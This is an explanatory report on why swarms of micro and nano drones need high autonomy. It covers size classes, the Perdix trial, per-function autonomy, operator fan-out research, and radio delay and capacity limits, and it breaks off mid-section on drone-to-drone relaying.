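# Swarms of micro and nano drones and why their scale forces high autonomy

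## What is a swarm of micro or nano drones?

A drone is an aircraft with nobody on board. A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate largely through their own sensing, radio messages and rules, while one person or a small crew directs the group as a whole. Micro drones are roughly hand-sized and weigh up to a few hundred grams, while nano drones fit in a palm and weigh a few tens of grams. These drones can be cheap, and a swarm can keep working after losing several, so people have proposed many uses for them. GAO's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a briefing from the audit agency of the US Congress, mentions planting seeds, tracking wildfires and finding missing people. Armed forces want swarms for reconnaissance and attack.

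One person supervising a hundred drones can do little piloting in the ordinary sense, which raises the question of how much the drones must decide for themselves and how much the person can still direct.

### Size classes

Robotics researchers commonly sort drones into four classes, from largest to smallest: standard, micro, nano and pico. *Nonlinear System Identification Nano-drone Benchmark* (Busetto, Cereda and colleagues, 2025) puts standard drones at half a metre across and a kilogram or more. Flight time varies by model, from a few minutes to about an hour for military drones under 2 kg, according to the survey *UAV-Mounted Aerial Relays in Military Communications* (2026). The Crazyflie 2.1, a 27 g four-rotor drone that many laboratories use, flies for 7 minutes on its standard battery, according to Bitcraze's data sheet, *Crazyflie 2.1*. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (Zango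 and Lan, 2026) reports flight times of only seconds for flapping-wing prototypes, which are at the bottom of the size scale.

| Class | Span | Weight | Total power | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | about 25 cm | about 500 g | about 50 W | minutes to about an hour |
| Nano | about 10 cm | about 50 g | about 5 W | about 7 minutes (Crazyflie 2.1) |
| Pico | 2 cm or less | 5 g or less | 0.1 W or less | seconds (flapping-wing prototypes) |

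Pico drones are still laboratory devices. Harvard's RoboBee, which weighs about 80 mg and flaps its wings like an insect, has historically needed a tether because it could not carry a sufficient power source.

Outside robotics laboratories, definitions of "nano" and "micro" vary. Zango and Lan reserve "nano" for drones under 50 g and 10 cm. *SoK* (2019), a survey of drone security, extends it to 200 g and starts "micro" at 250 g, leaving drones between those weights unclassified. NATO's 2009 table, which appears in JAPCC's *Strategic Concept of Employment for Unmanned Aircraft Systems in NATO* (2010), has no nano class and calls everything under 2 kg "micro". The US military uses neither word in its official scheme, which sorts drones into five numbered groups by take-off weight, altitude and speed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

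Size labels are applied inconsistently to the Black Hornet, a single-rotor scout that soldiers carry, so its weight in grams is a safer guide. The military survey lists an 18 g version as a micro drone, while Zango and Lan describe one of about 33 g as a nano drone. The current model weighs 70 g and flies for over 30 minutes, according to ASDNews' *Teledyne FLIR Defense Unveils Multiple Upgrades* (2025), and its maker still sells it as a nano-drone, although it is too heavy for the researchers' definition. Size classes also don't show how much a drone can do without a pilot, a complaint analysts have made about the American groups, according to the Congressional Research Service.

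### Four arrangements that share one name

GAO defines a swarm as a group of three to several thousand drones that perform missions together with limited human attention. Popular usage is even broader, and together the two cover four quite different arrangements.

Many drones can fly at once, each with its own pilot. According to Popular Science's *The Pentagon’s new drone swarm heralds a future of autonomous war machines*, pilots and sensor operators remotely control the large American Predator and Reaper drones. If fifty pilots sent fifty small drones at one target, the drones would look like a swarm from the ground, but the pilots would do all the coordinating, and every extra drone would need another person.

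A fleet under one supervisor needs fewer people. The supervisor assigns each member a separate job and checks on progress. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of several robots that each search a different area for disaster victims. Robots in such a team can have different abilities and explicit plans, and some never need to coordinate with the rest. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, an article from a British defence institute, favours a modest version in which one operator controls a salvo of drones, and software re-routes them or brings them back when they meet electronic jamming. In 2023, GAO noted that American law required a waiver for one person to operate more than one drone at a time, which made even a small fleet awkward.

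Drones at light shows fly in formations that designers planned in advance. This is automation, in which a machine follows fixed steps with little or no choice of its own. A show can involve a great many drones and still require almost no decisions in the air.

In a self-coordinating group, each drone adjusts its behaviour to what the others are doing. Kolling and colleagues use the word "swarm" only for groups like this. Their robots follow "local control laws", which set each robot's motion based on its own state and its immediate surroundings, including its neighbours. No one specifies the movement of the whole group, which emerges from these local reactions, as in a flock of birds. A single member would probably achieve little.

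"Swarm" here means the self-coordinating group. The strict definition is too narrow, because practical systems also accept explicit goals from a person and may pass messages well beyond the nearest neighbour. The drones in the best-known early trial took goals from a person and also passed messages that far.

### The Perdix trial

The US Department of Defense (2017) reported that three F/A-18 Super Hornet fighters launched 103 small drones called Perdix over China Lake, California, in October 2016. *‘60 Minutes’ showcases work at China Lake*, from the Navy's NAVAIR, dates the flight to 25 October. The jets released the drones through their decoy-flare dispensers at 0.6 times the speed of sound, in air at minus 10 degrees Celsius, and the drones then had to recover and begin flying. Each one weighed 290 g, had a wingspan of 30 cm and could fly for more than 20 minutes, according to the *Perdix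 Fact Sheet* from the Strategic Capabilities Office, the Pentagon unit that ran the project. Perdix is therefore a micro drone by both researchers' and NATO's definitions.

The Department of Defense listed three group behaviours: "collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying, and self-healing". Self-healing means that the group adjusts when drones join or drop out. The results look simple in the official video. Defense Daily's *DoD Office Launches Swarm Of 103 Micro UAVs* describes the drones flying together in a line, a horseshoe and a circle. International Business Times' *Military Drones* reports four missions, three over set targets and one in which the drones formed a circle 100 metres wide.

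More importantly, the people on the ground had to specify little. The fact sheet compares them to a sports coach who calls "plays", such as watching over a field, and leaves the players to run them. William Roper, who headed the Strategic Capabilities Office, described one such order in CBS News' *Preview* of its television report: "as a team go fly down the road". The drones then divided the road among themselves. Roper explained in an interview, reported in Stars and Stripes' *Pentagon unveils Perdix micro drone swarm*, that they did this by exchanging radio messages many times a second about where they were and what they were doing. No drone acted as leader. The drones could not swap one play for another, which the fact sheet presents as an advantage because operators could predict what the group would do without managing its details.

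The fact sheet also says the swarm was designed this way because controlling a hundred drones individually "would be overwhelming". That is an argument about human attention, and the trial fits it well. The trial is weaker evidence of performance, because the department was publicising its own project and its release doesn't report how many drones failed or collided, or how hard the operators worked. The trial does show that a group of this size could turn a short order into coordinated flight on a test range.

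### Autonomy, one function at a time

International Business Times reported that Perdix required no human control, while the fact sheet says operators direct the drones by calling plays. These accounts can both be true because a drone can be autonomous in some functions and not in others. It is more useful to define autonomy as the ability to choose actions from what the machine senses, without a human command for each, and to specify which function is autonomous. Six functions matter for small drones.

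Staying level requires the fastest reactions, because a four-rotor drone is unstable and tips over without constant correction. Busetto and colleagues flew a 45 g Crazyflie whose onboard chip calculated the required thrust and turning forces 500 times a second, faster than any human could. A laptop on the ground sent it a stream of target positions by radio, so the drone stayed upright autonomously but made no decisions about where to go.

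Avoiding collisions means detecting a wall or another drone and changing course or speed in time. This can also work under close human direction. The Black Hornet 4, for example, has obstacle avoidance, but an operator watches its video. Choosing a route is a slower process, in which a person names a destination or an area and the drone finds a way there around any obstacles.

Only a group of drones has to divide tasks. Someone or something must decide which drone covers which stretch of the road, and decide again when a drone drops out. A supervisor can do this for five drones with a map and some time. In the Perdix trial the drones did it themselves because, according to Roper, they were faster than a human would be.

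Recognising objects is a separate skill from all of these. It means judging from a camera image that a shape is a person, a vehicle or an open doorway. A drone that flies well may still be unable to recognise anything, in which case a human can study its images if the radio link has enough bandwidth to send them.

The remaining decisions are the grave ones, above all whether to use force. The Congressional Research Service describes "one-way attack" drones, which carry a warhead and dive into their target. Some can delay the attack while an operator evaluates several possible targets and selects one. Others fly at a target that people programmed before launch. These drones differ in when and how a person chooses the target, which does not depend on how well the drone flies. Zango and Lan divide the onboard software of a nano drone into perception, planning, flight control and coordination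 with other drones. Deciding whether to attack is not one of their layers, and a drone that can perform all four functions does not therefore have the authority or judgement to make that decision.

### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of military drones often describe a person as *in*, *on* or *out of* the "loop", the cycle in which a system senses something, decides what to do and acts. With a person *in* the loop, the machine must wait for that person's approval before it acts. With a person *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop or overrule it. With a person *out of* the loop, the machine completes the cycle and nobody can intervene.

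These phrases also need to be tied to a specific function, because an operator can have a different role in each one. When a drone searches a hillside for a lost walker, its operator is out of the loop for keeping it level and on the loop for its route, since a command can call the drone back. The operator is in the loop for deciding whether a warm patch in the image justifies sending a rescue team. Saying only that the drone has "a human in the loop" would leave out most of this. Being on the loop also requires enough time to intervene, and half a second is too short for a person to make real use of a veto.

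In the Perdix release, Roper stressed that people would always be in the loop in the Pentagon's future battle network. That is easy to believe about choosing which play the swarm runs, but people cannot have been in the loop for every turn that 103 aircraft made while trading messages many times a second. The assurance is therefore meaningful only if the speaker says which decisions it covers.

A human operator is useful even when the drones fly well and need no steering. Kolling and colleagues give three reasons for having one: an operator can notice and compensate for failings in the software, can know things the robots cannot sense, and can tell them when the mission's purpose has changed.

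### Many and small

The "scale" of a drone swarm refers to both the number of drones and their size, which cause different problems. A hundred aircraft of any size would exceed one person's "fan-out", the number of robots that person can operate effectively at the same time, if they were flown individually. They would also have to share the same stretch of radio spectrum. A single Crazyflie has neither problem but is limited by weight. Bitcraze recommends a load of at most 15 g, and Zango and Lan estimate that only 5 to 15 per cent of a nano drone's power is available for its electronics, because staying in the air takes the rest.

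Large numbers shift decisions from the operator to the drones, but small size limits how many decisions each drone can take over. The need for speed adds a further pressure, whatever the drones' number or size, because two drones about to collide cannot wait for instructions. The question is which of the six functions each pressure removes from human control, and whether decisions about the use of force must be removed too.

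## How many drones can one person control individually?

The operator's attention is the first limit on how many drones one person can control. Someone who handles drones one at a time can attend to only so many before the first needs help again. Researchers call this limit the operator's fan-out and express it as a formula. In experiments, people have managed anywhere from one robot to more than seventy. Most of that variation comes from how much the operator has to do for each robot, so a fan-out figure means little without a description of the task.

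### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, started from the share of a person's attention that one robot uses up. This depends on two quantities. Interaction time (IT) is the time an operator spends on a robot each time it needs attention. Neglect time (NT) is how long the operator can then ignore the robot before its performance becomes unacceptable. A full cycle lasts IT + NT, and the robot occupies the operator for IT of it:

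share of attention = IT / (IT + NT)

Fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into the operator's whole time:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

Suppose each drone needs 10 seconds of attention and can then manage alone for 50. An operator can attend to six drones in turn and finish the sixth just as the first needs attention again, so the fan-out is 60/10, or 6. With a seventh drone, every drone would perform unacceptably for ten seconds in each round. A car has a neglect time close to zero, so the formula correctly gives a fan-out of about one.

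Neglect time turned out to be hard to measure. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), first put simulated robots in random places, gave them random goals and timed how long they ran before getting stuck. The times were too long, because real users stepped in earlier. They saw a dead end coming, or they didn't trust the robot to solve small problems. The researchers therefore switched to activity time (AT), which runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their formula is:

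fan-out = AT / IT

The two formulas agree if the robot keeps working throughout the interaction. Olsen and Wood connect them through the overlap O, the fraction of the interaction time during which the robot is also active:

AT = O × IT + NT

A car keeps moving while its driver steers, so O is 1, AT equals IT + NT, and the 2004 formula becomes the 2003 one. A factory robot stands still while someone sets it up, so O is 0, AT equals NT, and the 2004 formula gives an answer one lower than the 2003 formula. If the six drones in the example hovered idle while receiving instructions, the 2004 formula would give five. The operator would still be looking after six drones, but only five would be doing useful work at any moment.

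### What takes up the time

Olsen and Wood suggest that interaction time has at least four parts. The operator first monitors all the robots and selects the one that needs attention next. The operator then switches context, recalling what that robot was doing and working out what has gone wrong. Next, the operator solves the problem, for example by finding a way around a building, and finally gives the command with a mouse, joystick or keyboard. In Olsen and Wood's experience, giving the command is a minor part of the total when there are several robots, so quicker controls alone would not raise fan-out much.

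Monitoring and selecting should take longer as the group grows, because the operator has more drones to check before choosing one. Context switching should also take longer, because the drones are likely to be in more varied situations and the operator will have been away from each one for longer. The other two parts depend mainly on the drone the operator is controlling. Steering around a building takes the same effort whether five or fifty other drones are flying, and a drone that can plan its own route removes much of that work.

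Even a small increase per drone matters. At 10 seconds per drone, an operator can attend to 60 drones once each during a ten-minute flight. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that each extra drone adds a tenth of a second to every interaction, so that with n drones the interaction time is 10 + 0.1n seconds. The limit for 600 seconds of activity is then the solution of:

n × (10 + 0.1n) = 600

This gives about 42 drones, at 14.2 seconds each. Longer flights that double the activity time to 20 minutes raise the limit to only 70.

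The same calculation applies to the Perdix trial, in which 103 drones could each fly for a little over 20 minutes. At a constant 10 seconds per drone, one person would need 17 minutes to attend to each of them once. With the extra tenths of a second, this would take about 35 minutes, and the drones would run out of power before the operator reached the last of them. Even at the constant 10 seconds, most drones would get only one instruction per flight, which is very little control over an aircraft that might meet an obstacle at any moment.

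### Testing the formula on simulated robots

Olsen and Wood tested their formula with simulated robots that had to find and touch ten targets in a maze. Users directed every robot by dragging a marker to its destination, but the robots differed in ability. A "simple" robot headed straight for the marker and stopped at the first obstacle. A "bounce" robot bounced off obstacles as long as it could keep getting closer. A "plan" robot could see a short distance around itself and choose a path. Because some early volunteers collected their pay without trying very hard, the researchers organised races with cash prizes for groups of eight. Each competitor had 18 robots, more than anyone was likely to use, and the researchers took the average number of active robots as the fan-out.

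| Robot | Dense maze | Sparse maze | Dense maze, lower-resolution display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounce | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plan | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

The robots' abilities made the largest difference. In the dense maze, the planning robots had 3.3 times the activity time and 3.5 times the fan-out of the simple ones. Fewer obstacles also raised fan-out, while a display that forced users to scroll lowered it.

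Nobody can directly time the thinking that goes into an interaction, so Olsen and Wood calculated interaction time by dividing activity time by fan-out. This calculation can't confirm the formula by itself, because it gives a result for any data. But the three robots had identical controls, so if the formula was right, their interaction times should have been the same. On the normal display, there were no statistically significant differences between them. On the lower-resolution display, interaction time was higher for the simple robots, perhaps because users were so busy steering a single robot that they did little planning.

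Another race varied the robots' speed. When the bounce robots moved five times as fast, they ran into trouble sooner, and fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62. The fastest simple robots had a fan-out of 0.89, so users couldn't keep even one of them moving all the time. Higher speed therefore lowers the number of drones a person can handle, even if the drones are no less capable. The calculated interaction time for the bounce robots also fell, from 3.51 to about 2.5, as users kept fewer of them active. One would expect this if monitoring and context switching take longer in larger groups.

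### Four to six robots in a maze

A more direct way to find fan-out is to keep adding robots until the team's results stop improving, a point that Olsen and Wood call the fan-out plateau. This method needs many runs for each team size. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) had twelve people each direct two, four, six and eight simulated robots in separate eight-minute sessions. The robots had to carry objects out of a maze. Whenever a robot reached an object, the user had to find a named city on a map, as a stand-in for analysing a camera image. The simulated maze blew up when time ran out, destroying any robots still inside.

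The number of objects collected rose until teams had six robots and then levelled off. People also lost significantly more robots with six or eight than with two or four. Their score, objects collected minus robots lost, was best with four to six robots. The best number of robots would change if a robot were worth more or less than an object.

Users did not spend longer on each interaction when they had more robots, and they were about two seconds quicker with eight than with two. This counts against the idea that context switching gets slower as teams grow, at least for teams of up to eight. However, Crandall and Cummings treated the choice of which robot to help as separate from interaction time, and users made worse choices with larger teams, less often picking the robot that a computer model identified as the best one to help.

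People were also poor judges of their own limits. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008) describes a follow-up study with 64 participants. In the basic version of the task, the average operator could not manage more than six vehicles. Operators who had eight could have left two parked, but on average they sent more than six into the maze within the first minute. In the last minute, they rushed to get the vehicles out, often too late.

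### When several drones need help at once

The basic formula assumes that each drone needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one, but in practice several may need help at once. If three drones need help at the same moment, for 10 seconds each, the second waits 10 seconds and the third waits 20. A drone flying at 5 metres a second covers 100 metres in 20 seconds, so it must at least be able to stop and hover safely by itself.

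Cummings and colleagues added this waiting time (WT) to the formula, as Crandall and Cummings explain:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

In the earlier example, with 10 seconds of interaction and 50 of neglect, an average wait of 10 seconds reduces fan-out from 6 to 3.5. Besides waiting in a queue, a drone may wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it is in trouble or has to pause partway through an interaction.

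Crandall and Cummings checked how well this version and three other methods predicted the fan-out of four to six robots they had observed. Without waiting times, the predictions grew with the size of the team that supplied the measurements, although fan-out should not depend on team size. Adding waiting times made the predictions steadier but too low. None of the four methods was consistently right. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why a limit exists than for predicting the limit for a new system.

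Better queues can reduce the waiting. In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Sycara and Lewis treat the operator as the server in a queue and the robots as customers. In their simulated search-and-rescue missions, people did better when robots reported their own failures. They also did better when the display listed all the requests than when it showed them one at a time in order of arrival.

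In a second experiment, failures took different lengths of time to fix, and one display directed people to the shortest job first. If three repairs take 5, 10 and 30 seconds, the average wait before a repair starts is under 7 seconds in that order and over 23 in reverse. People fixed more failures with the shortest-first display than when they took requests in order of arrival, though the difference was only marginally significant. They also missed fewer victims than people who saw the full list. For aircraft, a pure shortest-first rule would be risky, because the drone that needs the longest repair could be the closest to crashing.

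### Recent tests with drones

Maze robots move on the ground and can stop safely, so tests with drones are a better guide. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) presents a mixed-reality display that shows a drone fleet flying around a miniature three-dimensional city. Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, used it to supervise simulated drones as they inspected five buildings. The drones normally flew themselves. The pilots stepped in when a drone lost its satellite position or risked a collision, and they could steer any one drone by hand or change its route. The researchers paused each seven-minute test three times to ask the pilots questions, such as how many drones had stopped and why.

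| Drones | Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | Workload rating (1 to 10) | Inspection points per drone | Inspection points in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 4.2 | 39.6 | 198 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 5.8 | 38.2 | 382 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 6.3 | 32.1 | about 480 |

The fan-out formula gave a limit of 10.6 drones for this system. Xu and colleagues regard that as an upper bound, because radio delays and real danger would lengthen interactions, and they consider five to ten drones more practical. The total number of points inspected was still rising at fifteen drones, but operators' awareness of the drones' status had already dropped sharply at ten. An employer who looked only at completed inspections would therefore choose a larger fleet than one who worried about accidents.

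The pilots often improved the routes by hand when they had five drones, but most just responded to alarms when they had fifteen. One licensed pilot was comfortable with five, thought ten was "pushing it" and would attempt fifteen only in a simulator. The averages are rough because there were only six pilots and they differed widely.

Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology were more cautious, according to Aerospace America. They flew five drones at once, but each supervisor monitored only one. They then ran simulations in which a supervisor watched several aircraft, and showed operators still images of a display for ten. The operators expected that ten would badly divide their attention. In their paper, the researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new display. Virginia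 Stouffer, a consultant who attended their talk, understood them to mean that more than four would be problematic. This evidence is weaker than a measured drop in performance because the conclusion about ten aircraft is based partly on operators' reactions to still images.

Passenger aircraft leave less room for error. Wisk, which develops self-flying air taxis, is aiming for one supervisor for every three aircraft and has tested that ratio with NASA in simulated controlled airspace, according to Aerospace Testing International. American rules for small civil drones set a lower limit than any of these findings. The one-drone limit that GAO noted in 2023 still applies to anyone without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for mission-critical operations.

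### Seventy-six delivery drones

The clearest counterexample comes from parcel delivery. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) studied six professional pilots at Wing, a drone delivery company that helped design the experiment. The pilots supervised simulated deliveries across a 37-by-20-mile area around Dallas and Fort Worth. They had about 30 drones in the air during one hour-long session, and an average of 76 and up to 96 during the other. The study estimated their workload from body sensors, eye tracking and voice recordings.

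The pilots' workload generally stayed in the normal range, although the researchers' computer model had predicted overload in both sessions. The number of drones did not significantly affect their workload. Adams and colleagues say this result "debunks" the theory that more drones harm a pilot's performance.

That conclusion is too broad. The sample was only six people, and all of them did the busier session second, on the same day, so practice may have hidden some of the extra difficulty. A few pilots also still had not paused deliveries more than two minutes after a change in the weather that required it. Most importantly, the pilots were not controlling the drones individually. They watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather, and their main decision was whether to pause the whole system, which takes the same effort with 30 drones as with 76. The interaction time for each drone was close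 to zero, and the fan-out formula also allows a very large fleet when interaction time is that short.

The study does show that the number of drones alone is a poor guide to workload. At a working-group meeting hosted by NASA in July 2025, Adams argued that communication demands affected workload more than the number of drones did, according to Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025). A pilot who must talk to air traffic controllers, ground crews or other operators has less attention for the aircraft.

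### Why the limits differ

Michael Politowicz, one of the NASA researchers, told Aerospace America that the number depends on what the operator is asked to do. Keeping a drone level and on course takes nearly all of a pilot's attention, so a person can do it for only one drone. Checking routes and handling faults is occasional work, so one person can do it for perhaps five to ten drones. A person watching the weather for a fleet that handles its own faults can oversee dozens. The number also depends on the surroundings, because a drone over open fields needs help less often than one flying between buildings.

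Systems already in service vary just as widely. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* (Goodrich, Sujit and colleagues, 2011) cites an earlier review that found three or more people for each Predator drone, but one person for ten or twelve Tomahawk cruise missiles. The number of vehicles per person rose sharply where systems used "management by exception", which puts the person on the loop, instead of "management by consent", which keeps the person in it. The higher number therefore partly reflects a different definition of control, since the operator no longer makes most of the decisions.

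### Drones that depend on one another

All these calculations assume that the drones work independently. For other cases, Sycara and Lewis use "command complexity", which describes how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots, n. They borrow the notation from computer science, where it describes how a program's work grows with the size of its input.

Constant complexity, written O(1), means that one command is enough for any number of robots, as when an operator draws a search area on a map for the whole group. With O(n), effort grows in proportion to the number of robots, as when an operator sets a separate route for each one. Fan-out describes this kind of work. With O(>n), effort grows faster than the number of robots. This happens when an operator must personally coordinate robots whose actions affect one another, for example so that several drones attack at the same moment.

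Sycara and Lewis illustrate the third class with two robots pushing a box. When one robot pushes its corner, the box turns, so the operator has to move the other robot to straighten it and then return to the first. The operator can't ignore either robot for 50 seconds, because every command to one shortens the neglect time of the other.

The number of possible interactions grows quickly, because n drones form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten drones, 4,950 for a hundred and 499,500 for a thousand. Most pairs don't matter at any given moment, because two drones a kilometre apart can't collide. But in a crowded space, or when each drone's timing depends on the others, an operator would have to track far more relationships than drones. Sycara and Lewis consider this kind of control extremely difficult even for small teams, and they concentrate on the other two kinds. Constant complexity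 is the only one of the three that puts no limit on the number of drones, but it requires drones that can coordinate themselves and accept commands as a group.

### Hiring more pilots

These limits apply to one person, but an organisation can employ many. As Sycara and Lewis point out, adding operators is enough to control more robots if the robots don't depend on one another.

In its war with Russia, Ukraine relies heavily on huge numbers of small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers while wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. Each drone generally has its own pilot, often with a navigator or technician alongside, so a large supply of cheap drones is useful only with many trained people. But a pilot can fly one drone after another. If a mission takes half an hour, a pilot could fly 16 in an eight-hour shift. At that rate, 63 pilots could fly a thousand missions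 in a day, whereas flying a thousand drones at once would take a thousand pilots.

Several operators can also share a fleet. Aptima reports that the Langley researchers plan to have an operator hand over a faulty aircraft to a colleague, so that one person can concentrate on the problem while the other looks after the healthy aircraft. The handover takes time because the new operator has to learn what the aircraft was doing.

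Adding people doesn't increase results proportionally, however. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* (2010), Whetten, Goodrich and Guo asked 48 people to search for explosives with simulated robots, 16 of them alone and the rest in pairs. With six bomb-sniffing robots available, someone working alone kept 3.47 active on average, while each member of a pair kept 2.19 active, or 4.38 for the pair. Pairs found about 7 bombs and individuals found 5. In a harder version with extra robots for clearing mines, pairs found 30.5 mines, compared with 28 for individuals, so the second person increased the total by less than a tenth.

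Whetten and colleagues attribute much of this to the task, because there were only five buildings to search and the last mines were the hardest to find. The second person did make the work easier. In the harder version, members of pairs reported 27 per cent less time pressure and answered 42 per cent more questions from a simulated commander. Pairs also found more mines when one partner specialised in them.

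Operators may manage robots better when they have attention to spare. In a computer model by Whetten and colleagues, operators with free time returned to a robot before its performance had dropped to the minimum. Two operators with five robots each did better than one operator with ten, even after the researchers deducted 20 per cent to account for communication. The best amount of spare time depends on the model's assumptions, but the result suggests that organisations should treat fan-out as a ceiling and staff their fleets below it, which means hiring even more people.

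Coordinating drones closely is harder than putting many in the air. Pilots can avoid much of this coordination by taking different targets, flying at different heights or launching a few minutes apart, so that each can fly independently. These methods fail if fifty drones have to move through the same street together and react to one another's turns. Each pilot sees mainly what one camera shows and has to learn the others' intentions by talking. If a hundred pilots shared a voice channel on which only one could speak at a time, each would have an average of 0.6 seconds a minute to speak. Splitting them into ten teams with separate channels would give each pilot 6 seconds, but messages between teams would then have to pass through the team leaders while the drones kept moving.

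## Why can the drones not all be flown by radio from the ground?

A ground computer could replace the hundred pilots and their crowded voice channel, and fan-out would not limit it because it could follow every drone at once. But it would still depend on the radio link, just as the pilots do. Each drone would have to send its camera images or sensor readings down by radio and wait for a command to come back. The link delays every command, and all the drones have to share its limited capacity.

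### Delay

Two drones that are 0.4 metres apart and closing at 2 metres a second will collide in 0.2 seconds, about as long as a person takes to react. In *Human-Piloted Drone Racing*, Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza (2021) tracked the eyes of 21 experienced racing pilots in a simulator. The pilots' steering followed their eye movements by 220 milliseconds on average, by which time the two drones would already have hit each other.

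In real flight, video also takes time to reach the pilot, and commands take time to reach the drone. Mehmood, Ho and colleagues (*ReDrone5G*, 2026) measured both delays for a drone on two 5G mobile networks, a public one in Turkey and a private one in Norway. *AirSwarm* (2025) reports the delays for a small Wi-Fi drone hovering 10 metres from its control station. The table adds 220 ms for the pilot and uses half of each measured 5G round trip as the command delay.

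| Link | Video delay | Command delay | Total with pilot | Distance closed at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private 5G | 43 ms | 34 ms | about 300 ms | 0.6 m |
| Public 5G | 78 ms | 49 ms | about 350 ms | 0.7 m |
| Wi-Fi | 175 ms | 27 ms | about 420 ms | 0.8 m |

Delays are sometimes longer than these averages. On the public network, the round trip for commands took 150 ms or more about 5 per cent of the time. If a hundred drones had links that varied in the same way, about five would have delays that long at any moment. Faster radios would help only a little, because cameras, video compression and screens cause much of the delay. In a remote-driving test with a car, *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) found a delay of 150 to 160 ms from camera to screen, while 5G transmission typically takes about 20 ms.

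Racing pilots compensate for their reaction delay by looking ahead. In Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza's study, pilots first looked at a gate about 1.5 seconds before reaching it. They can do this because gates stand still, but they cannot anticipate a neighbouring drone's swerve in a gust.

Replacing the pilot with a ground computer removes the human reaction time but not the other delays. *UAV Control with Vision-based Hand Gesture Recognition over Edge-Computing* (2025) describes a system in which a drone sends video over Wi-Fi to a computer that analyses it and returns commands. The loop takes about 150 ms. If two drones 0.4 metres apart were flying towards each other at 1 metre a second each, they would close 0.3 metres in that time. Each would then have 5 centimetres in which to stop, which requires a deceleration about equal to the acceleration due to gravity. A four-rotor drone also has to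 tilt before it can brake.

Staying level allows even less delay, because a Crazyflie corrects its balance every 2 ms. Zango and Lan cite round trips between a Crazyflie and a ground computer of about 18 ms with the usual Python software and about 9 ms with faster code, which is close to the radio hardware's minimum. Even with the faster code, at least four corrections would be due before the ground computer's reply arrived. A drone this small therefore has to balance itself, even when it flies alone.

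Choosing a drone's route requires much less of the radio link than steering it does. 3GPP (2023), which writes the standards for mobile networks, specifies that a pilot steering with a stick needs to send a command every 40 ms, and that each must arrive within 40 ms. A drone that flies itself between waypoints, the marked positions along a route, needs at most one command a second. Each command can take up to a second to arrive, and the pilot needs no video. These looser requirements apply even at speeds of up to 300 km/h, whereas the standard covers stick steering only up to 60 km/h.

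### Capacity

The 3GPP figures also show how much data a thousand drones would have to exchange with the ground. The amounts below exclude the data that networks add to each message.

| Data | Per drone | 1,000 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Live video, for piloting out of sight | 4 Mb/s | 4 Gb/s |
| Status reports during stick steering | 17 to 28 kb/s | 17 to 28 Mb/s |
| Stick commands | 4.8 kb/s | 4.8 Mb/s |
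| Waypoint commands | up to 0.8 kb/s | up to 0.8 Mb/s |

The drone that Mehmood and colleagues tested sent video at 5.6 Mb/s on the public network and 14.6 Mb/s on the private one, both faster than the standard requires. A thousand such drones would send 5.6 or 14.6 Gb/s in total. The radio that normally controls a Crazyflie has a top speed of 2 Mb/s, too slow for even one of these video streams. Mobile networks are far faster, but 3GPP's requirements for drone services such as video are based on only 10 active drones in 200 square kilometres. A thousand drones above one square kilometre would be 20,000 times as dense.

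Video uses by far the most radio capacity. Sending waypoints to a thousand drones takes at most 0.8 Mb/s, a fifth of what one video stream needs. Radio capacity therefore limits how many drones can send video to the ground, but hardly limits how many a person can direct by waypoint.

Stick commands are also small, but a thousand drones would need 25,000 of them a second and would send back as many reports. On a single channel, each message would have 20 microseconds. At 2 Mb/s, that is enough time to send 5 bytes, but a stick command is 24 bytes long.

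Drones can share a radio band by taking turns or by using separate frequencies. *Infra-Swarm* (2026) argues that as a swarm grows, turn-taking causes too much delay and separate frequencies use up the available spectrum. With simple turn-taking, the delay grows in proportion to the number of drones, not exponentially as the paper says. If each drone needs 1 ms, ten drones wait 10 ms between turns and a thousand wait a second, which is still five times too long for the two drones about to collide.

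Mobile networks serve more devices by dividing the land into cells and reusing the same frequencies in different ones. This is harder with drones because a transmitter high in the air has a clear path to many masts. *An Overview of 3GPP Release-15 Study on Enhanced LTE Support* (2018) reports that airborne devices interfered with more cells than typical devices on the ground, which slowed other users' uploads. Large antenna arrays, which can separate signals arriving from different directions, only partly solve the problem. *The Essential Guide to Realizing 5G-Connected UAVs with Massive MIMO* (2018) reports that with these arrays, the average upload rate per drone fell from 8.9 to 2.7 Mb/s when the number of drones in each cell rose from one to five, which means five drones together sent only about 50% more data than one.

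Larger antenna arrays might serve more drones. *Massive MIMO for Drone Communications* (2017) proposes one big enough to serve hundreds of racing drones on the same frequencies at once. Capacity thus depends partly on money and preparation. A racing league can install antennas around its course, but a rescue team can't count on having them at a collapsed building.

### Passing messages from drone to drone

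Without masts, drones can relay one another's messages. Gupta and Kumar (2000), in *The Capacity of Wireless Networks*, worked out how much data each member of such a network can send. If n nodes share a channel that carries W bits a second, the rate available to each is roughly proportional to:

W / √(n log n)

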